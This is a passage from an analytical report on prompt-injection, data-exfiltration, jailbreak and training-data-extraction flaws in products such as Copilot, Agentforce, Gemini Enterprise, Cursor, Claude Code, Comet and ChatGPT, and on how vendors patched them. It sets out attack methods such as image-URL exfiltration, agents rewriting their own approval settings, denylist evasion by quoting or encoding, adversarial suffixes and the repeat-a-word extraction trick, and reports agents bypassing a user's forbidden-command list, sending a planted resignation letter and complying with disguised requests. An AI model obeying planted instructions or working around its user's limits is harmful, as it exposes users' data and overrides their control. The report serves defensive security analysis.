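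Reprompt was a new fault rather than a variant of EchoLeak. It affected a different product, entered through a link instead of an email, and exploited a check that the EchoLeak attack did not have to pass. Varonis said that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not vulnerable to it.

### SearchLeak in enterprise Copilot

Varonis then tried a similar link on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the prompt ran there too. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how a single click could expose emails, security codes, meeting details and company files.

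The link contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft's software placed each finished answer in a code block, so that the browser would show any image code as text instead of loading the image. But the browser displays an answer while Copilot is still writing it, so it requested the image before the code block was in place. The image address belonged to Bing, which was on the list of trusted domains. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, so Bing's servers passed the email title to the attacker.

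Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and assigned it CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its CVSS score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click a link. Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use.

SearchLeak combined variants of two earlier flaws with a new timing error. The prompt entered through a link, as in Reprompt, and data left through a trusted Microsoft service, as in EchoLeak.

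Microsoft had ample warning about Bing. Ravia's account of EchoLeak, published in June 2025, listed the trusted domains, including bing.com and all its subdomains. Anyone could have searched those domains for another service that fetches outside addresses. A full check would have taken some work, because the list had about thirty entries and several covered every subdomain. But most were Microsoft's own services, so the company was far better placed to check them than an outsider. Any search Microsoft made for variants after EchoLeak did not lead it to close the Bing route.

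Taler advises companies to assume that any trusted domain that fetches addresses for users could leak data, and to clean an answer as the browser displays it. Blocking such fetches across all trusted domains would come much closer to fixing the whole class of flaw than blocking them in Bing alone. Neither Taler nor The Next Web says which of the three weaknesses Microsoft repaired.

EchoLeak became public a year before SearchLeak, and Reprompt affected a different product. The Next Web therefore overstates the case against Microsoft when it describes the three as disclosures in six months, each of which bypassed the protections from the previous fix. The original EchoLeak attack email may well still fail, even though Varonis found another way to use a trusted domain.

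### CoSnitch in consumer Copilot

In December 2025 Varonis reported another flaw in Copilot Personal, which let a link run a prompt as soon as the page opened. Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, then asked follow-up questions about each explanation. One of the answers included an undocumented setting for links, and the researchers used it to build a link that ran the prompt.

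Varonis's two posts on Copilot Personal describe the q parameter differently. In *Reprompt*, the parameter was enough to run a prompt, but in *CoSnitch* it only filled in the text box, and the undocumented setting ran the prompt. This may be because Microsoft had made a point fix, turning off automatic running for ordinary links but overlooking an older setting that turned it back on. However, Microsoft received the CoSnitch report several weeks before it released the Reprompt repair, so CoSnitch did not begin as a bypass of the finished repair.

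Once the prompt ran, Copilot could search the victim's connected Gmail account, encode what it found and fetch a web address that contained the result. Reprompt extracted data in much the same way, so this part of CoSnitch is best understood as a variant of Reprompt that triggers the prompt differently.

CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory that did not need the special link. If a user asked for a summary of a malicious web page, hidden instructions on the page could save a note to Copilot's memory, as Rehberger had shown with ChatGPT in 2024. The note stays until the user deletes it, even if they change their password. Varonis does not say whether Microsoft's patch covers memory. A patch that only prevents new notes would leave the old ones in place, so users should still check what Copilot has stored.

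TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-24301 and says Microsoft patched it server-side. The United Nations University gives its CVSS score as 8.8, well above SearchLeak's 6.5, although both attacks needed a click and SearchLeak could reach an organisation's internal files. CoSnitch did not affect enterprise Copilot, according to Breached Company. Employees can still put work data at risk by connecting business accounts to the consumer product.

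### Code that Copilot could still find after its owners hid it

An assistant can also leak data by using a saved copy of something after its owner has withdrawn access. The Israeli security company Lasso discovered this when Copilot showed content from one of Lasso's own repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The repository had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine Bing had saved a copy that remained after the repository became private, according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025). The case did not involve files that organisations keep in Microsoft 365.

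In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lasso counted 20,580 affected repositories from 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. Its researchers found more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets in them, along with the names of over 100 internal software packages. An attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names, and the company's systems might install it by mistake.

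Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it "low severity", according to Best of AI's summary of TechCrunch's report. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* adds that the company considered the caching "acceptable". In December, Microsoft stopped showing links to Bing's saved pages in search results, but this was only a partial fix, because Lasso found that Copilot could still reach the data.

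Microsoft had some grounds for its rating, because anyone could have copied the code while it was public. But an old copy is much easier to find through a popular assistant than on a stranger's computer. Copilot could check that a page is still public before using a saved copy, or Bing could delete the copy once the page disappears. With either fix, the owners of exposed keys would still have to replace them.

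### ForcedLeak and Salesforce's expired domain

Salesforce's Agentforce runs AI agents that work with a company's customer records. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma reported that a stranger could plant instructions in those records through the ordinary website forms companies use to collect details of potential customers, known as leads. When an employee later asked Agentforce about a lead containing such instructions, the agent looked up other leads' email addresses and added them to an image's URL (Security Affairs, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*).

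Salesforce allowed images only from a list of trusted domains, but it had let one of those domains expire. The researchers registered it for $5, according to BeyondMachines. They could then receive the stolen data on their own server, at an address browsers trusted under Salesforce's rule. EchoLeak had instead relied on a trusted service that forwarded requests.

Salesforce regained control of the domain, as SecurityWeek reports, and corrected its list. On 8 September, 42 days after Noma's report, it also began enforcing "Trusted URLs". The Hacker News (2025) says this prevents Agentforce and Einstein, another Salesforce AI product, from sending output to untrusted addresses. Recovering the domain fixed one specific weakness, while the new rule is broader because it restricts what the agent itself can produce and does not rely only on the browser to refuse an image, as Willison describes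 it.

The new rule still depends on an accurate list. It would not have stopped ForcedLeak if the expired domain had stayed on the list, and it would not stop a trusted service from forwarding data as Teams and Bing did. Salesforce has to keep checking that each domain still belongs to the intended owner and that nothing on it will pass data to another server.

Enforcing the list also does not remove instructions that attackers have already planted in the customer database, where they can sit until an employee opens the record. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* passes on advice to search existing leads for unusual entries. Salesforce told Hackread that prompt injection was still a "complex and evolving area" and that its patches stopped output from reaching untrusted addresses. That is a narrower claim than saying the patches stop the agent from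 obeying planted instructions.

### GeminiJack and Google's separation of two products

Noma found a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for company data, and named it GeminiJack. An attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. An employee's routine search would then trigger those instructions and could expose emails, calendars and documents, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*.

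Google confirmed the report in August 2025 and worked with Noma on a fix before Noma published on 8 December. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google product for searching an organisation's data. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with the systems that index and retrieve documents, and fully separated the two products, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports.

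Salesforce had restricted where its agent could send data, whereas Google changed how documents reach the model. If Google's change keeps hidden instructions from influencing the model, it would also prevent harm that doesn't involve sending data out, such as a false answer. But customers will find it harder to check than Salesforce's restriction, which they can test by seeing whether the agent will produce a link to an address that isn't on the allowed list. Google has separated two products, but Gemini Enterprise still has to read emails and shared documents, and the separation alone does not stop it from following instructions in them.

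Google may need tighter control over outgoing data too. The software-security company Checkmarx reports that Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot Chat can both leak data through image requests, and suspects that most AI agents have similar problems.

Google's layered defence for Gemini Enterprise includes a filter called Model Armor. According to *Gemini Enterprise*, in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, the filter screens users' prompts and the model's responses for prompt injection, jailbreaks and sensitive data. It blocks what it detects by default, but it can be set to only inspect. In GeminiJack, the user's prompt was an ordinary search and the instructions came from a retrieved document, so a filter on prompts alone would have had nothing to catch. A filter on responses would have had a better chance. The AI Agent Index found no published internal safety evaluation of Gemini Enterprise and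 no outside test.

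## Restricting what coding and browsing agents may do

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and a browsing agent clicks and types in the user's own browser. Vendors also restrict what these agents may do, because an injection can make an agent delete files or run a malicious program even when outbound channels are closed. Usually the software asks the user to confirm a risky action, or checks the action against a list.

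### Confirmations that the agent could switch off

GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, normally asks the developer before it runs a command. In mid-2025 it did not ask before writing files in the project folder, and it saved its changes to disk immediately. That folder contains the project's settings file, and one of the settings turned off every confirmation. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* that a hidden instruction in source code or on a web page could make the agent change that setting and then run any command without asking the developer.

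A confirmation prompt protects the user only if the agent can't change the settings behind it. Let W be the files the agent can write without asking, and S the files that determine what runs or what needs approval. The prompt is reliable only if

W ∩ S = ∅

More files affect what a coding agent can do than first appears. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he named a file that defines tasks for the editor to run, and the entries that connect the agent to outside tools. Developers who use several coding agents often keep all their settings in the same project folder, so one agent could also rewrite another's permissions. Rehberger recommended that agents be unable to change any file without a person's approval.

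Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft said it was already tracking the problem, which is listed as CVE-2025-53773, and fixed it in its August security release. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12 as affected. Rehberger confirms the fix but doesn't describe how it changed Copilot's behaviour.

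The repair was incomplete. In a social media post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), the researcher Ari Marzouk announced that he had bypassed it. His attack changed a workspace file, which can override the settings of the folders opened with it, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack worked only if the user let the agent write files without asking. Microsoft published the new flaw on 20 November and fixed it in VS Code 1.106.2, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-64660 (GCVE-0-2025-64660)* (2025). The agents Cursor and Roo Code had the same weakness in their workspace files. Anthropic responded to a related settings-file attack on Claude Code by adding a security warning, which still relies on the user to stop the attack.

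### Approvals that came too late or lasted too long

Cursor's agent can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. An MCP file names each tool and gives the command that starts it, so anyone who can write to that file can run a program on the developer's computer.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, Cursor asked for approval before editing a sensitive file of this kind, but not before creating one. An injected instruction could therefore create an MCP file in a project that had none. Aim Labs, the team that found EchoLeak, demonstrated the attack with a message in a public Slack channel, which the agent read when its user asked for a summary. SC Media reports that clicking "reject" didn't help because Cursor had already saved the suggested change and started the command.

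Aim Labs reported the flaw to Cursor on 7 July 2025. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) says version 1.3 fixed it, but NVD lists 1.3.9, so the later version is safer to rely on. According to Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, the agent could create a sensitive MCP file without the user's approval. The fix presumably added an approval step. To solve the problem Aim Labs saw, Cursor also has to wait for the user's answer before saving the change.

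An attacker could exploit a second flaw, CVE-2025-54136, without tricking the model. Cursor required the user to approve each MCP entry once and afterwards checked only its name. Someone with write access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace it with a malicious one. Cursor then ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project.

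Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025, *CVE-2025-54136*) reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor didn't mention the flaw in the release notes, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt.

Before: run entry e without asking if the user has approved name(e)

After: run entry e without asking only if contents(e) match what the user approved

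The new rule is strict, but it covers only the entry itself. If an approved entry starts a script stored elsewhere in the project, an attacker could change the script without changing the entry. Charikov and colleagues do not report testing this case.

Tenable says that attackers had not used either flaw before the researchers told Cursor. In February 2026, Check Point described a similar problem in Claude Code in *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026). When a developer opened a malicious project, its configuration files could run commands and steal the developer's Anthropic API key. The attacker had written those files in advance, so stopping the agent from editing its own settings would not have helped.

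### Lists of forbidden commands

Developers who don't want to approve every command can let the agent run some automatically. Cursor once let users of this mode list forbidden commands, and it asked for permission only if the agent tried one of those.

The list blocked commands by their text, but an agent can write a command in many ways that have the same effect. Naamneh and Gold (2025), in *The Denylist Delusion*, found four ways past the list. The agent could encode the command, run it inside a second shell (the program that interprets typed commands), save it in a script and run the script, or put quotation marks inside its name. Because the shell ignores these quotation marks and the agent can always add more, Naamneh and Gold state as a theorem that every forbidden command has infinitely many unlisted equivalents.

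An agent can get past a denylist even when nobody is attacking. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user says he had forbidden npm, a tool for running JavaScript projects, because the agent kept starting his server. The agent started it anyway by setting a variable at the beginning of the npm command.

Cursor first told Naamneh and Gold that users should also have added shells and the command that makes scripts executable to the list of forbidden commands. That would have stopped some of the bypasses, but the quotation marks also disguise the name of a shell. Cursor later said it would withdraw the feature in version 1.3, and Backslash Security, where Naamneh and Gold work, confirms that it did. Withdrawing it was sensible, because users who trusted the list had a reason to let the agent run unattended, and the list was not reliable enough for that.

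### Permitted commands with unsafe uses

Software that has a list of permitted commands prompts the user instead of running a command that isn't on the list. This makes a disguised command more likely to cause an unnecessary prompt than an attack. But whoever writes the list has to know everything that each permitted command can do.

Claude Code ran a short list of commands without asking the user, including ping, host, nslookup and dig, which developers use to check network connections. All four can look up a domain name, so an attacker can use them to leak data, as Check Point did from ChatGPT's code container. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger says he found the list in the program's source code and asked Claude which entries someone could abuse, and Claude picked these four.

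Because of its training, Claude refused Rehberger's direct requests to read the file that held the keys, and refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use. But it complied when he disguised the request and used an ordinary domain. A tester who tried only the common testing domains might have concluded that the model was safe.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed taking the four commands off the list, so that Claude Code would ask before running them. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. Rehberger does not say whether Anthropic adopted his proposal, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", which is consistent with that proposal. Claude Code updates itself by default, and Anthropic later forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update, so few users can still be running the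 vulnerable version.

The remaining commands had unsafe uses too. In *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, RyotaK (2026) examined commands that Claude Code allowed because they normally only read data, such as sort, which orders lines of text. Anthropic had blocked the dangerous options it knew about but missed one that makes sort pass its data to another program, which can be a shell. For Git, which tracks changes to code, Anthropic had blocked the full name of a dangerous option, but Git also accepts abbreviations. Claude Code's list of permitted commands therefore depended on a list of forbidden options, which had the same weakness as Cursor's list of forbidden commands. According to RyotaK, Anthropic switched to an allowlist approach in version 1.0.93.

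Cursor's list of permitted commands had a more obvious flaw before version 1.3, when an attacker could hide any command inside a permitted one (NVD, *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*). A later flaw, CVE-2026-22708, was harder to see. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, found that Cursor ran some of the shell's built-in commands without asking, even if the user's list was empty. These commands can change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. One variable tells Git which program should display its output. An injected instruction could make the agent change that variable and then ask to list the project's branches, which is normally harmless. If the developer approved, Git would start the attacker's program.

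In that attack, the prompt showed the real command, and a careful developer would still have approved it. Some variants needed no approval. Lisichkin reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* lists the fixed version as 2.3. Cursor now asks the user about any command that its server can't classify. It also discourages users from relying on allowlists, and describes its own as "best-effort".

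Approved websites can cause the same problems as approved commands. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* records that, until version 2.1.163, Claude Code could open any page on huggingface.co without asking the user, even though attackers can publish their own material there.

RyotaK concludes that developers should prefer allowlists to blocklists. Lisichkin wants them to give up command lists and let the agent run anything inside an isolated environment. The Git attack supports Lisichkin's approach, since no list of command names could have caught it, while isolation would have limited the damage whatever the agent ran. But isolation is also difficult. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* describes domain lookups that left the isolated environment where Claude's code ran, even though that environment blocked web requests. Developers also often want the agent to work with real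 files and passwords, which isolation cannot protect once they are inside.

### Turning off images in Copilot Chat

In 2025, GitHub had to decide whether to repair a feature or remove it. Copilot Chat on GitHub's website answers questions about code using anything the user can access, including private projects. In June, a researcher at the security company Legit Security found that he could hide instructions in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. GitHub lets people write comments there that don't appear on the page, but Copilot still read them.

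GitHub's content security policy blocked images from outside servers, so the usual image attack failed. People who write documentation on GitHub can still include pictures from other sites through GitHub's own image server, Camo, which fetches an outside picture only if GitHub has signed its address. An injected instruction could tell Copilot to write a new address containing stolen code, but Copilot could not sign it.

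In Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, the researcher got round this by asking GitHub in advance to sign one image address for every letter and symbol, then putting the whole set into his hidden instructions. Copilot spelled out the private text in invisible images, and his server recorded the order in which Camo requested them. Radware exploited the same weakness in ChatGPT with ready-made links. An attacker may be able to collect valid signatures in advance, which casts some doubt on Reddy and Gujral's expectation that signed image addresses would have stopped EchoLeak.

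By 14 August GitHub had turned off images in Copilot Chat completely and blocked the use of Camo to leak data in this way, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. An earlier fix to Copilot Chat in VS Code had blocked only images from untrusted domains, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*. That rule would not have stopped CamoLeak, because the images came from GitHub's own server.

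Removing images blocks this leak no matter how an attacker arranges or signs the image addresses. Copilot users lose little, since most answers about code are text. But removing images does not prevent the injection itself. The researcher had also made Copilot recommend a malicious software package and put private code into a link for the user to click, and neither attack needs an image.

### Comet and the repair that seemed to work

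Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another, so a page on Reddit can't read the visitor's Gmail, even if the visitor is logged in to both. But a browsing agent can use both sites as the visitor does, so an instruction on one site can make the agent act on the other.

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a browser called Comet with an agent of this kind. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe testing it for Brave, which also makes a browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code from Perplexity, read the code in Gmail, and posted the address and code in a Reddit reply. An attacker could then take over the account.

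| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 25 July | Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retested Comet and found the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | In Brave's final test, the flaw appeared to be fixed |
| 20 August | Brave published its findings |
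| After 20 August | Brave found that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again |

Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and said it knew of no stolen data, according to the news aggregator Particle's *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* reports that Brave offers its own AI assistant and faces similar problems. Brave, as a competitor, stood to gain from bad news about Comet, but it also published the date the fix appeared to work, which helped Perplexity's case.

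The two companies may have been describing different things. One step in Brave's demonstration exploited a quirk in the web address of Perplexity's login page. Changing only the login page could have made the demonstration fail, even if Comet still obeyed instructions in web pages. Chaikin and Sahib do not say what Perplexity changed, so this is only one possible explanation for the test of 13 August. Brave's test after publication seems to have included variants of the demonstration.

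To address the whole family of attacks, Brave said browsers should mark web content as untrusted, check each action the agent proposes against the user's request, and always ask the user before a sensitive step such as sending an email. Brave also wanted browsers to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, because summarising a Reddit page doesn't require access to a mailbox.

Researchers continued to find ways to attack Comet. According to PPC Land, Brave found on 1 October that instructions hidden in a screenshot could also control the agent. In another attack, called CometJacking, a link contained instructions for Comet to encode personal data and send it to the attacker. Perplexity reportedly marked reports of that attack "not applicable" because it saw no security impact.

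### How OpenAI retrains Atlas against new attacks

OpenAI released its own browser with an agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. It had a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode, which helps users supervise the agent on sensitive sites. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations. Users still demonstrated successful injections soon after the launch. In one, reported by Fortune (2025), a button on a web page secretly placed content on the user's clipboard when the agent clicked it.

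Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explained how the company looks for such attacks itself. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train an LLM to attack the browsing agent. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond. The attacking model then receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions and revises the injection, repeating this several times before settling on a final version.

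This is an adaptive attack, and the attacking model can see the agent's full reasoning, an advantage outsiders don't have. OpenAI says the attack turned up strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. In one example, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

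OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to ignore attacks of this kind, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the new model to all Atlas users. Because the attacker model generates the attacks, the process can cover many variants at once, and OpenAI can repeat it whenever the attacker finds a new attack. But the post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI also built both the attacker and the defence, so the training won't include attacks that its own model doesn't generate.

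OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it does not claim that retraining will end the problem. It compares prompt injection to scams, which persist although people know about them. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts call the risks "a feature not a bug". An agent has to act on some of what it reads, such as the steps in a booking form, so nobody can train it to ignore everything on a page. Safe Url, OpenAI's check on outgoing requests, would not stop the agent from sending a resignation letter to the user's own employer.

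### What approvals cost the user

Many of these repairs add another approval prompt. Cursor now requires new approval after someone adds even a space to an MCP entry, and requires approval for every command it can't classify. Each prompt makes sense on its own, but Anthropic's testers became less careful as the number of prompts grew. OpenAI sensibly advises Atlas users to review confirmation requests carefully, but many may not keep doing so for long.

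Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack that puts instructions in the names of a project's files. The more files the attacker adds, the fewer actions the victim has to approve by mistake. The vendor will not release a fix because it considers the problem a matter for Workspace Trust, a VS Code feature that asks users whether they trust a project's authors. This replaces approvals of individual actions with a single decision about the whole project, which a developer may have to make before reading any of the code.

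Yet removing the prompts would be risky while models can still be fooled. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that even the most resistant model he tested, Claude Sonnet 4, could be tricked reliably. He concluded that GitHub could not yet reduce confirmations, according to The Stack. Naamneh and Gold describe the opposing pressure for fewer confirmations, since developers value an agent largely because it can work without them.

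Vendors can use the user's attention better by asking only about actions whose effects are easy to see. Atlas asks before some consequential steps, such as buying something or sending an email. In Brave's attack on Comet, a confirmation before posting could have shown the user a Reddit reply containing their own email address and login code. Most people would notice that something was wrong, but almost nobody would suspect a request to list a project's branches. Logged-out browsing would have stopped the Comet attack without asking the user anything, because the agent could not have opened the mailbox, but it would also have prevented the agent from answering the user's mail.

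## Blocking jailbreaks and training-data extraction

The harm in a jailbreak is in the model's answer, so neither approvals nor closed outbound channels can stop it. They can't stop training-data extraction either, in which someone gets a model to output text it memorised during training, including private details about people who may never have used the product. Vendors first tried filters that recognised the specific requests researchers had published, but these missed close variants. Some vendors now train safety classifiers on large numbers of artificial attacks instead.

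### Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define the problem precisely. If Gen is the model's routine for producing text, a passage *x* from the training data is extractable when a person who has never seen that data can find a prompt *p* for which

Gen(p) = x

ChatGPT at first seemed to leak very little training data. The researchers had it continue random snippets of text and compared its output with nine terabytes of public web data, counting only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. About 0.02% of its tokens belonged to such a match, compared with 0.85% for a presumably similar OpenAI model without the chat training. This suggested that the chat training had made ChatGPT less likely to reproduce memorised text but had not removed the text from the model.

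On 11 July 2023 researchers found a way to make ChatGPT output text from its training data. When they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it did so several hundred times and then produced unrelated text, some of it copied from that data. With $200 worth of queries they collected more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 16.9% contained details that ChatGPT had memorised.

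The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. The trick was already public because other people had come across it in early August, but they hadn't realised that the strange output was training data.

### The first filter and the phrases it missed

Soon after the paper appeared, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin tried such a request and received a warning that it "may violate our content policy or terms of service", although the terms did not explicitly forbid it (*Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation*).

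OpenAI also put a filter on its API, the interface that other companies use to build products on its models. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) are security engineers at Dropbox, which relies on those models. They report in *Bye Bye Bye* that the API refused any prompt that contained enough repetitions of one token. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer word or a phrase takes several. Nasr and colleagues had reported that asking the model to repeat a word of several tokens never released training data, so a filter for repeated single tokens appeared to cover the whole attack.

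The fix did not hold. On 8 January 2024 the Dropbox engineers sent GPT-3.5 a prompt that repeated a two-token phrase, which they had found by chance, 2,048 times. The model replied with text from the manual of a programming tool, and more than 100 tokens matched the published page. A day later another two-token phrase made GPT-4 produce a long passage from the Book of Genesis. Neither text was private, but the attack could still extract memorised material, from GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5.

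The two teams may have got different results because Nasr and colleagues asked the model to repeat the longer words, whereas the Dropbox engineers put thousands of repetitions into the prompt themselves. If so, OpenAI based its filter on a limit specific to Nasr and colleagues' experiment.

Dropbox reported its findings on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed them, and by 29 January its API also blocked prompts with repeated phrases of several tokens. Dropbox's engineers had also shown that an eight-token prompt could keep GPT-4 generating text for ten minutes, which an attacker could use to waste computing power. OpenAI did not accept that this was a bug, but it added a time limit in response.

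The first filter addressed only a specific attack. The second covers many more prompts, but it still works by detecting repetition in the user's input.

### The memorised text stayed in the model

Neither filter removed any memorised text from the model. Nasr and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million different sequences of 50 tokens. They thought the true number was more likely to be in the hundreds of millions, but that estimate assumes ChatGPT behaves like a smaller model they had studied in more depth. Any other prompt that makes the model drop its usual conversational style might release some of this text.

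To remove a memorised passage reliably, a vendor would have to delete it from the training data and retrain the model. Deleting duplicate pages, a simpler measure, did not help in these tests, although models seem more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. In Pythia, a family of open models, versions trained with duplicates removed reproduced slightly more memorised text than the ordinary versions. The rate was 0.58% of tokens against 0.45% for the smaller model, and 0.60% against 0.55% for the larger one.

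A vendor could also compare each answer with its training data and block any that contained a long exact match. This check would not depend on recognising the attacker's prompt, and the vendor, unlike the researchers, has the actual training data. But it would also block legitimate requests for a Bible verse or the text of a software licence, and an attacker could try to evade it by asking the model to alter the text slightly.

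OpenAI's filters protect only OpenAI's service. Breitenbach and Wood say the attack also works on other companies' models and open-source models, so an organisation that runs its own copy of a model needs its own filter.

*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes a way past input filters that, as of October 2025, could still make Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drift from repetition into other text, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini just kept repeating. The researchers did not try to extract training data because they considered it too expensive. They cited an earlier test in which Gemini 1.5 Pro drifted in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting tokens were training data. That percentage is no lower than the rates Nasr and colleagues measured for several open models, so Gemini 1.5 Pro had evidently memorised text as well. Its main protection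 is the cost of sorting the real passages from the nonsense.

### Adversarial suffixes

Blocking jailbreaks by filtering published ones is even harder if a program can write new ones. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced such a program, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply. The search can use 25 requests at once, which favours suffixes that also work on other requests. Suffixes found on one small open model nearly always worked on larger models of the same family, and some worked on models from other developers.

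A vendor can block a published suffix by refusing any prompt that contains it, but an attacker can run the program again to get a different one. *AmpleGCG* (2024) points out that GCG made the problem look smaller than it was, because it keeps only the best suffix from each search and discards many others that would have worked. A vendor could easily block the few that remained. *AmpleGCG* therefore presents a model trained to generate suffixes in such large numbers that no list of known strings can keep up.

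The recording of *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) shows one of the GCG researchers setting out to demonstrate the attack live on ChatGPT in December 2023, months after it was published. He joked that somebody in the audience might be pushing an update as he spoke. He was using GPT-3.5, already an older model, but he evidently thought the attack had a fair chance of working.

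One broader defence measures how improbable a prompt is as ordinary language. For a prompt of *T* tokens, its perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

Random-looking jailbreak suffixes have high perplexity, meaning a language model assigns them low probability, so a filter can reject them without a list of known suffixes. But researchers soon developed attacks that search for fluent wording, which passes the filter.

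Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined how jailbreak suffixes work inside the model. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer should begin. Successful suffixes have an abnormally strong influence on how the model processes those tokens, and the most universal suffixes, which work on the most requests, have the strongest influence. Suppressing this influence at least halved the attack's success rate with little loss of usefulness. Because the defence targets the mechanism rather than the wording, it should also work on new suffixes. However, the same discovery let the researchers make some suffixes up to five times more universal.

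In May 2026, the New York Times still listed GCG attacks among jailbreak methods, in an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. In the article's main example, which needs no special program, Italian researchers got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests as poetry, which a filter for gibberish isn't designed to block.

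### Training a filter from a few reports

A vendor can use a newly reported jailbreak to produce training data. An LLM writes many variants of the attack that make different harmful requests. The vendor adds harmless requests and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The vendor then measures how many attacks still succeed, including variants kept out of the training data, and how many harmless requests the classifier now blocks. The last measurement is essential because a classifier could stop every attack by blocking every request.

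In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this process. They argued that vendors should plan to repair jailbreaks quickly, because nobody had built a defence that stopped every jailbreak and attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. Their experiment used GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each with a classifier that checked the user's prompt before the model answered.

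The researchers chose six kinds of jailbreak. Some hid the request in a cipher, some led the model towards a forbidden subject over several turns, and others filled the prompt with examples of a model complying. For each kind, they gave the defence one or a few successful examples. A second LLM summarised how an example worked and wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak.

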